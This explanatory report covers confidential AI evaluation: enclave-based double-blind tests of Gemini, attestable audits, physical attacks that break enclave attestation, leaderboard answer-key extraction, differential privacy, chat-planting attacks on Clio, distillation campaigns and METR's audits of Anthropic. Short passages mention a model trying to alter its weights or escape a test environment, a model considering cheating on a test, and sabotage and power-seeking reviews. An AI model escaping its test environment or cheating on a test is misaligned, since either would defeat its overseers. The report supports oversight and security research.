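Even a very secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, that come from public software libraries and reveal nothing on their own. The proposed solution therefore lets the developer hide the part of the code that shows how the operations fit together. The enclave checks that the hidden part calls only functions on an allow-list that both sides can read, none of which can send data out of the machine. An evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way, but its allow-list must also exclude functions that could expose the model.

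PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages this process. Each side can first upload a mock version of what it holds, with the same format but invented contents, which the other side uses to write and debug its code. Both then upload their real code and secrets, read what the other has not redacted, and approve or refuse it. They also agree in advance who receives the result.

### The 2024 trial

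OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models. The trial used public stand-ins for the secret material. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran on a machine in Microsoft's cloud.

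Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Receiving the model and the data, running the test and returning the results took the machine only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Five rows are far too few to show how much computing time a real evaluation would take, and the organisers treated the trial as a measurement of the human procedure. That procedure would probably take longer in a real evaluation, because people approve things faster when nothing valuable is at risk.

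The trial also let the researcher proposing a test see the model's whole architecture, which no developer of a frontier model would accept. Participants found that the process included too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates behind it.

### The 2026 tests on Gemini

The 2026 tests by AVERI and Singapore's institute used real secrets on both sides. The AVERI test ran on a machine with an Intel main processor and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The prompts can therefore be reused to test the next model,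 but Google can't check the grading or study the failures unless the evaluator shows it some examples.

Trask and colleagues do not report the scores, the number of prompts, the running time or the price. Their figure of less than 5% for the extra computing time comes from earlier work on the H100 in 2023, not from this test. The tests are good evidence that two organisations with real secrets can agree on such an arrangement and carry it out, but they provide no evidence about how safe Gemini is. All the main accounts come from organisations that took part.

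The arrangement fell short of the design in two ways that matter to an evaluator. Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confine all of it to an allow-list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also cannot reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build requires a private signing key, although the source code and measurements are public.

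These gaps affect the parts of the design meant to replace trust with checking, so AVERI still had to take Google's word for some of what the hidden code did with the prompts. The enclave makes it much less likely that somebody at Google would accidentally feed a log of test questions into the next training run, since no readable log exists. But a company determined to steal the questions would have found more openings than the design intends.

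In March 2026 CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards and best practice. The agreement doesn't oblige any developer to accept a double-blind test.

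### Results that outsiders can check

In the Gemini tests, the parties checked the attestation themselves, and everyone else had to trust their account. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design in which the public can do some of the checking.

The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions. The developer then sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, produces a single overall result, and signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log, so anyone can see what score the model with that hash got on that test, while the model and the questions remain secret.

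After the audit, the design has the developer run the public service in an enclave too, which starts only if the hash of the loaded model matches the one in the log. Users get a signed statement with every answer, linking it to the audited model and its score. This guards against a company having one model audited and selling another, which a proved test score alone doesn't rule out. Trask and colleagues describe no such link between the Gemini they tested and the one Google's customers use. The drawback is that the developer has to run its whole service in enclaves, not just one test.

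Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics processors, so they had to compress the model to fit.

| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
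| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics processor. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a graphics processor, and the enclave itself roughly doubles the running time. Newer protected graphics processors should therefore remove most of the slowdown, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version to have an overhead as low as five times.

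Compression raises a more lasting problem, because the design lets a developer have a compressed model audited and then sell the full one, with a signed statement that the enclave made the compressed model from the full one. That statement shows only where the compressed model came from, though Schnabl and colleagues treat its audit as a valid approximation. In their results, the full model scored over seven points higher on general knowledge, partly because it could also take in longer texts. A similar gap on a test of dangerous abilities would make the full model look safer than it is.

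Enclaves from different makers can run the same audit independently, and readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the enclaves.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes signed records of this kind for public agencies that use an AI model to help score research proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. An appeal board can still check that the agency used the declared model and guide on the unaltered proposal. Bicakci stresses that this does not show that the score was fair.

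### How much trust the hardware deserves

Trask and colleagues present an enclave as a system that still requires trust. Its guarantee is only as good as the user's reasons for thinking that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude. An ordinary customer usually has good reasons to think so, because a chip maker that helped a cloud company spy on a client would risk its reputation for little gain.

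In the Gemini tests, Google owned both the model and the cloud and also checked the attestation, so one of the two supposedly neutral parties had an interest in the outcome. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Anthropic and AISI used Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation. A developer with its own cloud could also run its model on a competitor's machines, but it would then have to trust the competitor's enclaves with its weights.

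Three attacks on enclaves published in 2025 have made physical access to the machine a more serious concern. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all require access to the machine itself, but they let attackers extract secrets that the enclave is supposed to protect. SecurityWeek reports that the first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but that TEE.fail also worked on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves, with equipment costing under $1,000. TEE.fail also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the enclave in the main processor.

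These secrets include the keys that sign attestations. That may be worse than a leak of the data, because, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, whoever has such a key can in principle sign a valid report for any software at all, without even having the chip. An evaluator would see a flawless attestation for an enclave that did not exist. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for a secure enclave.)

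Intel (2025) replied to TEE.fail by restating that its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. This position is defensible for most customers, because locked cages and cameras keep strangers away from the machines in a data centre, but they don't keep out the company that owns it. In the Gemini tests, the party with physical access was the one not supposed to see the prompts, and the tests used the same kinds of Intel and Nvidia protection that TEE.fail had defeated the year before.

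There is no sign that Google did this, and it would be a strange risk to take for a set of benchmark prompts. The risk makes more sense when the secrets are more valuable. Gloria Z considers agreements between states to limit AI development, where the party under inspection owns the machines and may influence the chip makers. She says inspectors would have to plan for threats including physical attacks, collusion and secret backdoors.

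Enclaves can also fail without any attack on the chip. WhatsApp uses them to run AI on private messages, and the security company Trail of Bits describes 28 issues it found in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Eight were high severity and could have let attackers get around the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used them to make the enclave run extra code without changing the attestation. Trail of Bits explains how the issues it discusses were fixed. An evaluator who wants to rely on an enclave needs someone to do this kind of audit first, and few evaluators could do it themselves.

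More openness from chip makers would help. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that hardware is hard to inspect, but she notes that several projects have produced open designs for security chips, some of which are already in commercial products. Physical defences can also help. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at a May 2026 meeting on verifying AI discussed enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. An evaluator that trusted the enclosure's builder could check it even on the developer's own premises.

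### Larger models, internals and long tasks

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and it ran on one graphics processor. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and current enclaves are not practical for running them at scale. Two terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of 25 processors like the one in the AVERI test. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged that confidential tests would need to become significantly more efficient to work for frontier models. The Gemini tests have since shown that a commercial model can be tested this way, but spreading a model across many machines is still only planned. It also brings a new risk, because the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model's design, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial.

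Enclaves already work with models of intermediate size. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report running GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight linked graphics processors with enclave protection. Another gap in the Gemini tests was that they covered only the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find risks that its answers may not show. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell works, ran the GLM-5.1 experiment to see whether evaluators could do this inside an enclave.

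Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from UK AISI that copies out the numbers passing between a model's layers as it runs. The enclave protection made this 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. The slowdown is larger because the main processor normally sends the graphics processor one instruction per token, but has to send hundreds when the tool copies out these numbers. The enclave encrypts the connection between the processors, which delays each exchange.

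The inspection tool adds more time than the enclave does. In one comparison, a job that took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use took 1.567 seconds with the inspection tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a slowdown of about a third would not rule out an occasional audit. It is harder to say whether developers would agree to one. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so nobody had to decide how much information about a secret model's internals an evaluator could take away.

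Long tasks are harder to fit into the design. In a hacking test, for example, the model may write its own programs and use tools that connect to other machines. Both parties approve all the code before a double-blind test begins, but they can't approve programs that the model writes during the test. A simulated network for the model to attack would also have to run inside the enclave, because traffic to an outside network could carry secrets out. None of the trials so far included such a task.

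Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer. If a model tried to alter its weights or break out of its test environment, they suggest, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. The measurement described above would not trigger this stop by itself, because the machine takes it at startup. Gloria Z points out that a program can change after launch without changing the launch measurement. The system would need to keep measuring itself as it ran, and to distinguish a model tampering with its surroundings from one writing files as part of its task.

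## What can people still learn from the answers that are released?

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can hide secret information throughout a calculation, but the result can still reveal it. People can work out a test's answer key from scores, facts about individuals from statistics, and much of a model's ability from its replies. The remedies are to release less information or make it less precise, so honest recipients also learn less.

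### How scores reveal the answers to a test

Suppose a leaderboard has 100 yes-or-no questions with a secret answer key, and gives every entry an exact score. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject answers "yes" throughout and scores 52. They then change only the first answer to "no". The right answer is "no" if the score rises to 53, and "yes" if it falls to 51. They do the same for each question up to the 99th, and get the last one by subtraction, because the first score showed that exactly 52 answers are "yes". After 100 entries they know the whole key, and the next entry scores 100.

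Rounding the scores slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the leaderboard rounds to the nearest five, 52 appears as 50 and 53 appears as 55, so a contestant at 52 can carry on as before. One who starts at 50 first has to change several answers until the displayed score moves. Limiting the number of entries works better, as long as nobody opens extra accounts. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, relied mainly on such limits when *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a different remedy.

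Their leaderboard shows a new score only if an entry beats the best displayed score by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, the contestant above sees 50 after the first entry. No single change can take the true score above 55, so the next 99 entries also return 50. The contestant would have to get at least four more questions right at once to change the displayed score.

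For $k$ entries and $n$ questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With Kaggle's method, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of entries. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's possible error by ten and the Ladder's limit on error by about 1.26. When Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on real entries from a Kaggle competition, the ranking was very close to Kaggle's, so honest contestants lost little.

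The guarantee needs a large test, however. With 100 questions and 100 entries, the formula gives a limit of about 36 percentage points even before constant factors, which is too loose to be useful. Halving the limit takes eight times as many questions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

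### Differential privacy

Exact statistics about people have the same weakness. If a company announces that 41 employees have asked its chatbot about bankruptcy, and the figure drops to 40 when it removes one leaver's records, everyone knows what the leaver asked. In 2006 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from such comparisons. It requires some randomness in the published result. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

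$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller epsilon ($\varepsilon$) means more privacy. At 0, the result doesn't depend on the data, so it is useless. At 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a person's record was in the data could become at most 62% sure after seeing the result. At 10, the factor is about 22,000, so there is very little protection. The epsilons of separate releases also add up, so 20 counts drawn from the same records, each with an epsilon of 0.5, have a combined epsilon of 10.

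For a count, the usual method is to add a random number $x$ from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}.$$

One record changes a count by at most one, and shifting this curve by one changes its height by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the random number lies between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. The company might therefore publish 43 or 38 instead of 41, and a reader couldn't tell whether one person's departure had changed the figure.

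An error of six hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it is twice as large as a count of three. If nobody did something, the published count will still be three or more about 11% of the time, so a researcher who looked at 1,000 kinds of dangerous request that no user had made would see counts of at least three for about 110 of them. Safety researchers often look for events this rare, such as three users who wanted help with a pathogen, and they could not tell those three from noise. Protecting each person rather than each conversation takes even more noise, 20 times as much if a person can have up to 20 conversations in the data.

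### Studies of private conversations

AI developers hold the best evidence of how people use AI, but it consists of private conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a system in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries of large groups. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and notes, for example, what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
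2. Software groups similar notes together and discards any group with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is acceptable.

Several other AI providers have since built systems to study their users' chats, and researchers have used such systems to study education, health and the economy.

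Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside researchers asked their own questions about Claude conversations. Anthropic believes it was the first of its kind. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered their questions for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages, whereas chat logs handed over in a lawsuit contain the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo, which was more than earlier research had suggested.

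Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists further precautions. The pilot left out business and API customers, and Anthropic staff read every summary before passing it on. They removed or redacted less than 5% of the summaries in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards.

The privacy made the research harder to check because nobody could read the conversations behind a category. A badly worded question could produce misleading results without anyone noticing. For example, if a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people use Claude for less casual purposes than those in WildChat, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data.

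Anthropic also paid for a test in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the summaries. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They failed to identify users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

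Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who plants chats that get Clio to reveal someone else's chat. They ran a local copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they named one. The model that grades Clio's summaries for privacy failed to detect major leaks.

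Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because it publishes the period of a study only afterwards and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that some groups already send Claude millions of messages. Their point about volume is fair, but their experiment always included the victim's chat in the data. In a real study, that chat would also have to be among the 250,000 conversations sampled from a very large number, which the attacker can't arrange. The 65% figure is therefore good evidence that the automated safeguards can fail together, but a poor estimate of the risk to any particular user.

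They argue that only a formal guarantee would be enough, and mention one system, Urania, that offers one. A formal guarantee of the kind described above would bring back the noise, but Clio already loses rare events because it leaves out small groups. If the minimum group size is 50, a dozen people's questions about the same weapon won't appear in the results, and a higher minimum will hide more. Anthropic's own safety staff can still investigate individual accounts, so they can see dangers that outside researchers using the system can't.

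### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a company's model without seeing its weights, and the student may pick up dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards.

In February 2026 Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)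 covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
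| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Some of these exchanges came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' requests to Claude and shown them its replies, which exposed the customers' passwords and internal documents to a company they had not chosen.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation,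 according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

The exchange counts come from a company that competes with those it accuses, though nobody else has the records to produce them. They also measure activity, not how much the student models improved. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) mentions experts who doubt that distillation alone explains how fast the Chinese models are improving.

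Developers are most concerned about revealing a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers, because these can contain useful information that the answer omits. OpenAI therefore hides the full reasoning and shows users a summary. To test how much this helps, it trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact reasoning and the other with only what users see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and with less it did worse than the other copy. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The result suggests that hiding it gives real but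 modest protection, since a competitor can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

OpenAI has made the hidden reasoning much harder to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. New attacks may succeed more often.

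Developers also look for suspicious patterns of use, block the accounts involved and share what they find with each other and with governments. Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity. It saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. The law gave developers less help, at least until the summer. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

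### What the defences cost honest researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to supervise as well as harder to copy. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, so a customer who sees less of it may notice too late to prevent damage. O'Shei offers no measurements, but the concern applies at least as much to evaluators, because a summary of the reasoning may leave out the one sentence in which a model considers cheating on a test.

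OpenAI's API now also discards a model's hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message in the conversation, and Anthropic stops new API accounts from making such edits. These edits are useful to researchers, who may, for example, want to change one instruction while keeping the model's reasoning fixed to find out which of the two led to a harmful action.

Limits on queries make rare failures harder to find. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. That is nearly a third of the volume Google reported for a whole distillation campaign, and it covers only one kind of failure. An evaluator who opens an account and sends all those requests at once would match one of the warning signs on the US agencies' list, maximum usage from a new account.

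Researchers also face more identity checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic tightened its verification of educational and research accounts. According to Xataka, in March 2026 Anthropic also began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones without telling users, and it withdrew the measure after a researcher discovered it.

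The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to users suspected of distillation, which means training another model on those answers. This could spoil a competitor's training data without alerting the competitor. It is also the agencies' most troubling recommendation from an evaluator's point of view. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would be testing altered answers that ordinary users never get, and would have no way of knowing.

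## How much must outside auditors see, and who controls what they publish?

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can find dangerous behaviour, but can't rule it out or determine its cause. To do either, auditors need to examine the model's internals, read the company's records and question its staff. Anthropic gave one auditor much of this access in 2026, then removed most of the important evidence from the auditor's public report.

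### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's prompts | Whether the model misbehaves on those prompts | Whether it would misbehave on others, and why |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words or the model's full reasoning | How close the model came to a different answer, and sometimes whether it suspected a test | Anything the visible parts leave out |
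| White-box | All the internals, including the weights, and the freedom to retrain the model | What the model could do if someone removed its safeguards | How the company trained, uses and protects the model |
| Documents and staff | Training records, internal test results and interviews | How the company reached its conclusions about safety | Whether the company has shown everything |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), partly because trying prompts is a poor way to search for failures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given answer. The auditor can then concentrate on the changes most likely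 to make the model comply with a harmful request. Withstanding such a search is a much harder test than refusing a few thousand handwritten prompts.

White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may be unable to, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. Fine-tuning can often remove the refusals, which lets the auditor find out which is true. The difference matters a good deal if someone might steal the weights, because the thief could remove the refusals too.

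A black-box auditor may not know which part of a product produced an answer. When a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the model's answer. If the filter blocked it, anyone who gets past the filter will reach a model that complies.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how the company trained the model and what it found in its own tests. They call this "outside-the-box" access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a good example of why. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR could not have learned this by testing the finished model, even with access to its weights.

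The same is true of the safeguards around a model. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026, with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research, also revealed vulnerabilities.

### Theft and cost

Developers object to deeper access mainly because of theft and cost. Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and evaluators are targets too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held frontier weights would attract more capable ones.

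Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can have white-box access without holding a copy of the model. The developer can let the auditor run tools on the model remotely or in a secure room on its own premises, and back either arrangement with a contract. This works well for protecting a frontier model's weights, which are too large to memorize, but less well for protecting knowledge, because a valuable training method may fit into a few sentences that an auditor can't forget after reading them.

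That may be why developers guard some documents more closely than the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some subjects, such as computing power and training, are too commercially sensitive to make public, and that other safety information could help malicious actors.

A weaker objection is that audits take up the time of staff who know the model well. METR's March review alone required answers to more than two dozen questions, some after several exchanges. But this expense is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

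### Four levels of assurance

A reader who hears that a company has "passed an audit" needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- *AAL-1* is the best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
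- *AAL-2* is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company.
- *AAL-3* would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks.
- *AAL-4* would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings.

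The top two levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company has not hidden or altered anything, such as by running a model on undisclosed machines or editing a log before handing it over. Interviews and documents can make such deception unlikely, but the company supplies both. Zero-knowledge proofs, secure enclaves and similar methods could reduce the need to trust the company, but they can't yet cover everything a frontier developer runs. An AAL-4 auditor would also need enough staff to follow the work of a large company, and few auditing bodies have that many.

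At any level, a finding can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them stops being true.

### Handling what auditors cannot publish

Companies usually have auditors sign a nondisclosure agreement, which makes the auditor legally liable for revealing what it learns. An agreement that covers only trade secrets leaves the auditor free to criticise, but one that requires the company to approve the final text can let the company control the conclusions.

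*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that only some of the audit team should read more sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a stricter agreement. Fewer people can then leak it, but the rest of the team has to accept their colleagues' interpretation of it.

If even that is too risky, an AI model could read the material and give the auditors a summary or analysis, as Anthropic's Clio system does with users' conversations. In both cases, people who see only the summary can't check whether it left out a fact they needed. The auditors would also need to ask who chose the model and wrote its instructions, since a developer could influence the summary through either.

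An auditor can write a full report for directors, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version for the public. METR did something similar in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

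### A case from start to finish: METR and Anthropic

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about how far AI is automating the company's own research. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none believed it could.

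Anthropic gave METR a private document with the survey questions and details of how it had followed up on the answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five, but nobody whose answers implied a low risk, which may have put pressure on the five to lower their estimates. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person among those who said no.

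METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result in a revised report.

Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

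METR's staff worked on this question from 12 August to 29 October, with far more access than before. They read a private version of the report and interviewed employees. METR lists the internal data they saw, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, the test scores of internal models and forecasts for future ones.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez reports that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of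 the speed-up to AI. On the central figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold, but the top of the range is well past it.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

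METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the redactions left the public relying on its judgement much more than METR considered ideal.

Earlier reviews lost far less:

| Review in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic's review changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR made one minor point less revealing |
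| May, on automated research | A private document with details of the evidence | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October, on misaligned models | The internal version of the August report | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor edits |
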